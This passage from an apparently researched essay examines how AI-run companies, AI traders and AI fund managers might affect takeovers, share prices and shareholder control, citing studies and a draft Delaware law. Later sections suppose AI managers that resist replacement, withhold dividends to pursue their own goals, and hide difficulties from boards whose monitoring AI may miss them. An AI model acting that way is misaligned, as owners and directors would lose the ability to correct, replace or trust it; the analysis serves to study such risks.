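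The researchers replaced the informed traders with Q-learning programs, which try different orders, record the profits and gradually settle on what has worked. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. They still learned to place smaller orders than competing traders would, so their profits were larger and prices became less informative.

The programs reached this result in two ways. In markets with little random trading and many investors who ignored news, they traded cautiously until the price moved sharply, then traded aggressively for a while, which punished any program that had ordered too much. In markets with more random trading, they traded cautiously because they stopped using good strategies too soon, like the pricing programs that experimented too little. A large order sometimes loses money because random traders push the price the wrong way, and after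 a bad loss a program may stop placing such orders. Dou and colleagues call this second behavior "artificial stupidity".

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested whether anything was deterring the programs from trading harder. They copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to order more for a single period, and compared its rival's behavior with that in the original. In their main trading market, Q-learners had moved 86% of the way from competition to a cartel. Yet the rival did not react, and the trader that ordered more made money. When the programs could also learn from orders they had not placed, the restraint disappeared. This supports the explanation based on faulty learning. It doesn't rule out the other explanation, because their market had no group of investors who ignored news.

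Prices would be noticeably less informative if informed traders formed a cartel, but far from useless. In Tran and Yu's standard market with two informed traders, each orders 0.71 units per unit of the asset's value if they compete and 0.53 if they form a cartel. From those figures, the total flow of orders would account for about 67% of the variation in the asset's value under competition and 53% under a cartel.

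More capable systems may not make this mistake. Using step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.5 traded almost exactly like a competitive trader. The smaller GPT-5.4-nano held back even more than a cartel would have, apparently because it was following a crude rule rather than colluding.

Dou and colleagues describe their study as a proof of concept, and all of their traders used the same algorithm with the same settings. The traders also learn the simulated asset's true value at the end of every period, so they soon know whether they were right. But in a takeover, nobody may ever learn what the company would have been worth under managers it never had. According to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), few studies have observed AI agents trading with one another in a live market.

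### When AI analysts find slack sooner

AI could also make prices more accurate. An analyst system could read every filing an oil company had made, compare the cost of each well with rivals' costs, and find that the company's forecasts for new projects had been too high for ten years. Investors would sell once they saw this, and the price would fall years earlier than it does now. An AI manager could write persuasive reports, but it would have to keep them consistent with suppliers' accounts, customers' orders and its own earlier promises.

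There is some indirect evidence that trading by AI could make share prices more informative. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) cites a study in which hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 2% to 4% a year more than other funds, after allowing for the usual sources of return. Those funds presumably knew something that prices did not yet reflect, and their trades would have moved prices towards it. They might also have traded faster on short-lived news that had little to do with management. Another study cited in the paper found that algorithmic trading can lead investors to do less research, which makes prices less informative about companies.

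Galanis's own experiment tested whether AI traders could combine what each of them knew. Three traders received separate clues about whether a security would pay $1 or nothing. Together, the clues were enough to determine the answer, but each trader had to infer the others' clues from how the price moved. Across 1,772 markets, the typical final price implied a probability for the correct answer of close to 100% in the two easier versions, 73% in a harder one and 50% in the hardest, no better than guessing.

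In April 2026 Galanis repeated the test with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They did better in the three easier versions but not in the hardest, where prices were near 50% instead of strongly favoring the wrong answer as they had before. That change would still help a takeover bidder, because a price near 50% is less misleading than one that strongly favors the wrong answer. Human traders have similar limits in such puzzles, and newer AI systems may do better.

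Even excellent analysts usually judge a company against its peers, so they could miss a mistake shared by all the AI managers in an industry. To find it, they would have to work out from first principles what a better manager could achieve.

### When a higher share price leaves shareholders worse off

Even if share prices measured companies' future profits perfectly, they would leave out some of shareholders' interests. Christiano had asked how the aim of benefiting shareholders could disappear from companies with loyal AI managers. In a 2021 comment, collected in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, the researcher Eric Drexler questioned whether companies have that aim even now. He argued that in practice they try to raise the value of their shares, which is "manifestly not the same" as benefiting shareholders.

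Drexler's comment gives three examples of how a company can benefit while harming its shareholders. It may raise its profits by poisoning the place where they live. It may make its customers dependent on it and then exploit them, including those who are shareholders. Or it may gain a little by destroying a rival that its shareholders also own. If company A becomes worth $1 billion more by wiping out company B, which was worth $5 billion, someone who owns 1% of each loses $40 million overall. A's share price still rises, so its managers appear to be doing a good job.

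These conflicts affect ordinary savers, since anyone with a broad index fund owns competing companies and buys from many of them. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, note that a General Motors shareholder about to buy a car may prefer lower car prices to higher profits. Telling managers to consider their shareholders' whole portfolios would stop A from destroying B, but it would also give the two companies a reason to raise their prices together.

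Shareholders also have moral views about how a company makes its money. Hart and Zingales argue that an unrestricted takeover market would override these views, a process they call "amoral drift". In their example, a company can earn $100 million cleanly, or $150 million while causing $60 million of pollution that harms other people. Most of its shareholders would vote for the clean option, so the company is worth $100 million. A bidder that cares only about money offers $120 million for all the shares and promises to buy every share it is offered. It also says that if it wins control, it will force out the remaining shareholders at a price that values the company at $110 million.

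Someone who owns a few hundred shares and dislikes pollution may still sell to a bidder who plans to pollute. If the bid fails, a shareholder who sold at the bidder's price can buy the shares back for less. If it succeeds, a shareholder who didn't sell is forced out at the lower price. One small holding will almost certainly not decide the outcome, so the shareholder feels little responsibility for the pollution and sells. Everyone else reasons the same way, and the bidder pays $120 million, starts polluting and makes $30 million. A board that foresees this may start polluting first to keep its independence.

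The process does not work in reverse. Someone who wanted to clean up a polluting company would have to pay $150 million for a company that would be worth only $100 million once it was clean. Shareholders might gladly vote for the same change, because it would cost each of them only a small part of the $50 million.

The example requires shareholders with strong principles. They will vote for the clean option only if they count each dollar of harm to strangers as a loss of at least 83 cents to themselves. If the pollution did $200 million of damage, 25 cents would be enough.

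An AI-run company's share price can be low because its manager is loyal. If a loyal AI manager gave up $50 million because shareholders wanted it to, the company's share price would be as low as if a disloyal one had wasted $50 million. Cheaper bidding would expose both companies to takeover. The best protection is to let shareholders vote. Hart and Zingales accept that amoral drift is weaker in the United States than it was, because poison pills in effect force a bidder to win a vote, and Delaware law makes it hard to force out the remaining shareholders at a much lower price. But they think many directors still believe, wrongly, that the law requires them to maximise the share price.

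Bond and Levit (2026), in *(Ir)responsible Takeovers*, find that the free-rider problem also protects against harmful bids. Unless the bidder can force them out cheaply, small shareholders will hold out against a harmful bid just as they would against a good one. However, shareholders who hate owning a harmful company may sell because they expect the bidder to do harm.

Bond and Levit think this helps explain the 2021 takeover of Vectura, a British developer of inhaled medicines for lung disease. The tobacco company Philip Morris International offered £1.1 billion for it, and 35 health organisations warned shareholders against accepting. The offer of 165p a share was above the market price but below the 200p or more that the shares had reached in 2019 and 2020. Holders of 75% of the shares accepted, including many funds that marketed themselves as responsible and were not supposed to own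 tobacco companies. Those funds could hardly have kept their shares once Philip Morris controlled the company.

Companies would still face some pressure to put profit first if hostile bids were blocked. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, in the Harvard Law Review, examines OpenAI and Anthropic, which both limited investors' power over their boards. It argues that employees and suppliers with a stake in future profits can push for profit as hard as investors can. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, a major investor and supplier. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him soon left.

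### Whose valuation the price would express

In case (b), AI also manages the funds that hold the shares, and those funds do most of the trading. The price then depends on what AI systems will pay, although the money belongs to people.

Suppose a share pays $5 a year indefinitely and savers could earn 10% elsewhere at similar risk. The share is worth $50 to them, but if the systems that run the funds have learned to accept 7%, they will bid the price up to about $71. Now suppose that better managers could pay $7 a year, which would make the share worth $70 to savers. A bidder who wanted to install them would have to pay more than that just to match the market price. The current managers are wasting almost 30% of what they could pay out, but no one could tell that from the share price.

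A saver could benefit from this mistake by selling at $71. But the buyer would be a fund that invests other people's savings, so those people would lose what the seller gained. Savers as a group would still receive $5 a year for each share.

Share prices would track what human owners can eventually spend only if companies paid out cash at some point and investors expected it to reach people. A share can rise for years without the company paying anything, because each fund expects to sell it to another. The funds would also need to value that cash as their savers would. A retired teacher who needs an income next year should not have a fund that is willing to wait fifty years for a payout. And if savers cared about pollution or the prices they paid as customers, the funds would have to consider those concerns when they voted, because the share price would not reflect them.

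*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that traders built on the same model may share its mistakes. At least some well-financed traders would therefore also have to be free of those mistakes. One fund that correctly demanded 10% could refuse to buy at $71, or bet that the price would fall, but it might then trail its competitors for years and lose its clients before it was proved right.

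Savers could reduce that danger by judging funds on the cash their companies paid out over ten years or more, rather than on last year's share prices. But developers now replace their AI systems within months, so no system would have a ten-year record when a pension fund had to decide whether to use it. The fund could test the system on old data or judge it by recent returns, but those returns would depend on prices that similar systems had helped to set.

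## Whether human owners would keep the votes, the legal powers and the proceeds

Owners who could not judge an AI manager from its company's share price might still be able to dismiss the directors, refuse a merger or take their money out. These powers would protect owners only if people still held them by law and could use them when AI systems ran both the bidder and the target and advised everyone involved.

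### Delaware's draft law for AI-run companies

Delaware, where more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered, requires every director of a corporation to be a human being, and the UK requires each company to have at least one human director. An AI system is not a person in law, so it cannot be a director in either place, though human directors could come to follow its advice on almost everything. The rules ensure that shareholders have somebody to elect, sue and replace, but that person may not understand what the board approves.

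A draft Delaware law would let an AI system be the legal manager of a new type of business, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated June 2, would let applicants test the AIC for up to two years under state supervision. Spotlight Delaware (2026) reported that legislators would not consider the draft until 2027, and nobody had introduced it by November 19, according to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026). In October, James Comer, chairman of the U.S. House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

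Each AIC would have a single owner, either a person or a Delaware company. Only companies and other organisations could apply during the trial, and each would name an individual to act for it. That individual might be the only human involved in the business. The owner would file the founding papers, choose the AI system and provide the starting cash. The system would then run the company and keep a signed record of everything it did.

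The owner of an AIC would have far more power than a shareholder in a listed company. It could read any record, retrain the AI system or order a payout without the system's agreement. It could also dissolve the AIC at any time and keep whatever was left after paying the creditors. But it could not manage the business itself for long. If the AIC lost its AI manager, the owner would have to appoint another within 30 days, or a court could dissolve the AIC.

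The draft limits payouts to protect creditors. Suppose an AIC has assets of $50 million, debts of $30 million and a required minimum capital of $5 million. It could pay its owner at most $15 million, and only if it kept at least $5 million in cash and enough capital to carry on its business.

Hostile bidders could not easily discipline an AIC. Its owner can sell only the whole company, so a bidder has no small shareholders to approach and no share price to show that the business is doing badly. The bidder would have to persuade the owner to sell or, if the owner is itself a company, buy that company. If a listed company owned the AIC, its board would hold the power to retrain the system or demand a payout, and its shareholders would again have to influence managers by electing directors.

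### What an AI manager would owe its owners

Directors and officers of an American corporation owe it fiduciary duties. The duty of loyalty forbids them to put their own interests first, and the duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. Shareholders can sue directors who breach these duties.

Fagan (2026) argues in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that these duties will matter less as companies automate. Owners give managers discretion because nobody can foresee everything. A manager ordered to buy raw materials at a set price would miss a bargain if the market fell, so the owners let the manager decide, and the law requires the manager to do so loyally and carefully. If a machine can calculate the best purchase, the owners can instead write the rule for buying into the company's charter or a contract. Fagan expects the manager of a fully automated company to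 resemble a trustee looking after property. The manager's legal duties would then be less about business judgement and more about protecting what the company owned.

Fagan's example is an automated newsletter that collects articles, emails them to subscribers and takes their payments. Decisions about control are much harder to automate. Warner's board had to decide whether to accept $30 a share or wait for more, and no rule written in advance could have settled that. Fagan accepts that companies will need discretion as long as some changes are unforeseeable. The duty of loyalty would therefore remain important in takeovers even if it became much less so in purchasing.

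The Delaware draft imposes duties of loyalty and care on the AIC's owner, but requires the AI manager only to follow the operating agreement and the statute. The general law of agency might add a duty of loyalty for the manager, but an AI system has no money of its own to pay damages.

A lawsuit also needs a defendant. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that AI systems can copy themselves, merge and vanish, so a court may be unable to tell which system did something, or on whose behalf. The paper proposes an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which AI systems would run but identifiable people would have to own. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. The owner would give an AI manager a secure digital certificate, and the manager could pass limited permissions to other systems. Actions taken without the certificate would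 have no legal effect. Anyone harmed by an action taken with it could trace the action to the owners, who might be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

The proposal also relies on the AI systems' incentives. An AI system needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, and the A-corp would hold both. Arbel and colleagues therefore expect managers to share control only with systems that have the same goals. A-corps that shared control with systems that had different goals would squander their resources and fail. The surviving A-corps would pursue consistent goals, and courts could deter them from causing harm by making them pay for it.

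This would do more for people injured by a company than for its shareholders. The surviving goals would be those of the AI managers, and a manager that needed resources to pursue its own goals would have a reason to avoid paying dividends and to resist any bidder that planned to install a different system. If so, AI managers might behave like Marris's growth-seeking executives without caring about size or status. A manager whose goal was to serve the owners would not pose this problem, but owners may be unable to tell the difference. The law would therefore have to let a new owner cancel the old manager's certificate. Otherwise, the old manager might keep running the A-corp after a takeover.

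### Who decides what shareholders may vote on

Shareholders might want a company to limit what its AI system can do, for example by forbidding it to make large acquisitions without their approval. In the United States, Rule 14a-8 requires companies to include qualifying shareholder proposals in their voting materials. The votes are usually advisory, but a shareholder can use them to raise an issue without paying for a proxy fight.

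On September 16, 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed abolishing the rule, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026). Under the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), state law and each company's own documents would determine what shareholders could propose. If the company left a proposal out of its materials, a shareholder could still raise it at the meeting if state law allowed. But the company would have more freedom to decide how to cast the votes of shareholders who returned its voting form without ticking a box to prevent this.

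Investor advocates fear a "race to the bottom" as Delaware, Texas and other states write their own rules, according to Law360's *Investors Wary Of State Shareholder Proposal Retrenchment*. States have a financial reason to please the people who choose where to register a company. Delaware, for example, gets more than $2 billion from company taxes and fees, about a third of its revenue, according to Spotlight Delaware. An AI running a company could compare the rules of all fifty states and recommend registering in the one that gave shareholders the least say. Shareholders would normally have to approve the move, and they would keep the right to elect directors in any state.

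### What directors would learn from an AI chief executive

Directors can use their powers well only if they know what is happening in the company. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which AI makes this harder, even when the chief executive is human.

In the model, a chief executive finds a possible deal and has to judge it. Without help, the executive is right half the time. The board can help with deals that are too hard for the executive, but asking for help suggests low ability and makes dismissal more likely, so an executive who fears dismissal will keep quiet. The owners therefore choose a board friendly enough to keep a chief executive even when a better one is available, because otherwise the board would hear about too few problems.

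Now suppose the executive can consult an AI adviser confidentially and at almost no cost, and that the adviser can judge 60% of all deals correctly. It will do worse on the deals the executive can't judge alone, because those are harder on average. In the model, it gets 60% of 60%, or 36%, of them right. Out of 100 deals, the executive needs help with 50. The adviser can judge 18 of these correctly, and the executive still needs the board for the other 32.

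The executive now has less reason to risk asking. To keep hearing about the remaining problems, the owners choose an even friendlier board, which dismisses fewer executives. Because the job is safer, the owners can also pay less, which exactly cancels the benefit of the extra security. The executive is no better off, and the company is worth less because it keeps weaker executives.

AI can also make executives better at judging deals themselves. That raises the company's value, although it too leads to friendlier boards and lower pay. Ferreira and Li find that giving directors AI as well only partly offsets the effect on boards. To reverse it, AI would have to improve directors' skills much more than executives'.

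All of this assumes that AI cannot do the chief executive's job. An AI chief executive could be easier to supervise than a human one, depending largely on whether it minded being replaced. If it did not, it would have no reason to hide its difficulties, and the owners could appoint a strict board without losing information. Directors could also read its records and test it on old deals.

If the system wanted to keep its position, it would have the same reason as a human executive to stay silent, and the owners could not offset its job security by cutting its pay. It would also seldom need the directors' advice, so they would lose the conversations in which they now form an opinion of a chief executive. They would have to rely on its records instead. No human board could read a record of every action in a large company, so the directors would need their own AI system to read it. The model's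 result about boards concerns human careers, so it does not prove that the directors' system would have to be better than the one running the company, but a system of equal ability might well miss what the other had carefully hidden.

### Sellers who leave and sellers who stay

A takeover lets shareholders get away from a management they distrust only if the bidder pays in cash. Suppose a company is worth 80, and an AI-run bidder worth 300 offers 90 for it. The purchase would make the bidder bigger, which is its aim, but the company would be run no better. If the bidder pays cash, the target's shareholders have 90, and the bidder's shareholders are left with a company worth 290.

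If the bidder pays in new shares worth 90 at its current price, the target's shareholders will own 23% of a combined company worth 380. Their stake will be worth about 88 rather than 90, so they bear some of the cost of the bidder's overpayment. The takeover also replaces the target's AI managers with the bidder's, and if the new managers waste a tenth of the combined company's value, the stake falls to about 79, less than the shareholders had before the bid.

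Shareholders who receive new shares in a merger can sell them, but the buyers get the same managers, and if many people sell at once the price will fall. The law mostly treats a listed share as being as good as cash. In Delaware, shareholders who oppose a merger can often ask a court to award them the fair value of their shares in cash, a right called appraisal. It generally covers shareholders who have to accept cash, but not those who receive only listed shares, so shareholders usually lack it when they most need a way out.

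Paying in shares gives the bidder's own shareholders more say than paying in cash. American stock exchanges generally require their approval when a company pays for an acquisition with new shares equal to 20% or more of its existing shares. In the example the figure is 30%. If the bidder paid cash, its shareholders might get no vote, although they would bear the whole loss.

### Where the cash can go

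A shareholder who has sold for cash can spend it, buy a house or lend it to a government. But if AI runs every company, anyone who wants to buy shares in another company has to trust another AI manager, and switching helps only if some managers pay out more than others.

When one person buys shares from another, cash only moves between people. People as a group take money out of companies only when the companies pay it out through dividends, share buybacks or bids financed with company funds, and they keep it out only if they don't then buy newly issued shares. A cash bid therefore benefits owners by getting money out to them even when the new managers are no better than the old ones, as Jensen saw in the oil industry.

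If the bidder has no human owners, as in case (c), sales that benefit each seller may still leave people as a group worse off. Suppose a share pays $5 a year and an ownerless company offers $55 for it. The owner gains by selling, because a similar share costs $50 elsewhere. But the more shares ownerless companies buy, the fewer are left for people to buy with the proceeds. People who sell late may find that $55 now buys an income of only $2 or $3 a year. Rising share prices would slow the buying, because ownerless companies would have to pay more too. If they could afford to keep buying, people would end up with a great deal of cash and no claim on what most companies earned.

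A rule that companies must pay out a minimum share of their profits would reach owners who never receive a bid. Suppose a company earns 10 a year, pays out a fraction *p* and reinvests the rest at a return *r*. If shareholders could earn 10% elsewhere, the company is worth

10*p* / (0.10 − (1 − *p*)*r*)

If a company paid out all its profits, it would be worth 100. The table shows the effect of making a company raise its payout from half its profits to 80%.

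| Return on reinvested profits | Value if the company pays out 50% | Value if it pays out 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 77 | 93 |
| 15% | 200 | 114 |

The rule recovers most of the value that a growth-seeking manager would waste, but it badly harms a company with good projects. The harm would be smaller if the company could raise the money again from investors who liked its plans. But if AI systems also managed the investors' money, that check would be only as reliable as those systems' judgement.

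A right to force liquidation would be stronger. Shareholders of a Delaware corporation normally cannot dissolve it unless the board proposes this, whereas the owner of an AIC could do so at will. If a company's assets would fetch 60 when sold separately, its managers would have to keep it worth more than 60 to avoid liquidation, even if every potential bidder would run it just as badly. Takeovers cannot set such a minimum, because they depend on a bidder who would run the company better. But 60 is a low standard for a company that could be worth 100, and the assets would fetch even less if many companies liquidated at once. Shareholders who needed money quickly might also vote to break up a company that was about to become more valuable.

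### What safeguards would cost

One safeguard would be to require a human vote before control of a large company changed hands. Shareholders already vote on most mergers, but in case (b) AI systems would cast many of the votes on behalf of savers. The law could make funds ask savers how to vote, but someone with $50,000 spread evenly over 500 companies would gain only $30 from a 30% premium on one of them, so most savers would not vote or would ask an AI system what to do.

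A fund could instead choose 200 of its savers at random and pay them $1,000 each, or $200,000 in total, to hear both sides. They would still depend on AI systems for much of their information, but they could question those systems and disagree with one another. The vote would be most valuable on the bidder's side, where people lose money if the bidder overpays.

Votes also take time and can fail, which makes bidding more expensive and incumbent managers safer. In the earlier example, where the best rival could make a company worth 85, a compulsory vote that raised the cost of bidding from 2 to 4 would make the managers safe if the company were worth 81 under them, instead of 83.

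Another safeguard would be to require a named human behind every bid, as Arbel and colleagues propose for every A-corp. This would help shareholders see who stood to gain and give courts someone to question. It would not ensure that the bid was a good one, since David Ellison was widely known to be behind Paramount's. A bidder could also pay someone to lend their name and sign whatever the system produced.

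Making that person liable would discourage this, but it would add to the cost of bidding. If a bid had a 1% chance of leading to a $1 billion judgment, insuring the person would cost at least $10 million. Delaware's draft instead protects the owner of a properly funded AIC from liability for what the AI does, unless the owner used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or should have known that it was acting outside its stated purpose. The draft also exempts the records that companies submit to the programme from public disclosure, so outside investors might learn little from the trial.

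The law could also limit companies that no human owns. The Delaware draft would dissolve an AIC that lost its owner and forbid one AIC from owning another. But an AIC could buy an ordinary Delaware corporation, and the draft does not forbid that corporation from owning an AIC. State officials could refuse such an arrangement during the trial. A permanent law would have to require that people ultimately be entitled to the profits, however many layers of ownership there are.

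A strict version of that law would also apply to charitable foundations that own businesses, and if it exempted them, others would imitate them to qualify. The law would cost some shareholders money by excluding bidders that might have offered the highest price. Companies could also move to a country without such a law, or hide who owned them.

Fagan worries about businesses that keep running after everyone has lost track of their owners. Such a business might avoid tax and undercut competitors that pay it. Fagan would let the first person to gain control of the software become its owner, and would have governments or charities offer a bounty when no one would otherwise find it worthwhile to try. This would work like a takeover in which the raider pays no shareholders, and it would put a human owner back in charge. It would also give people a reason to break into companies and erase ownership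 records, so courts would need a reliable way to tell an abandoned company from a stolen one.
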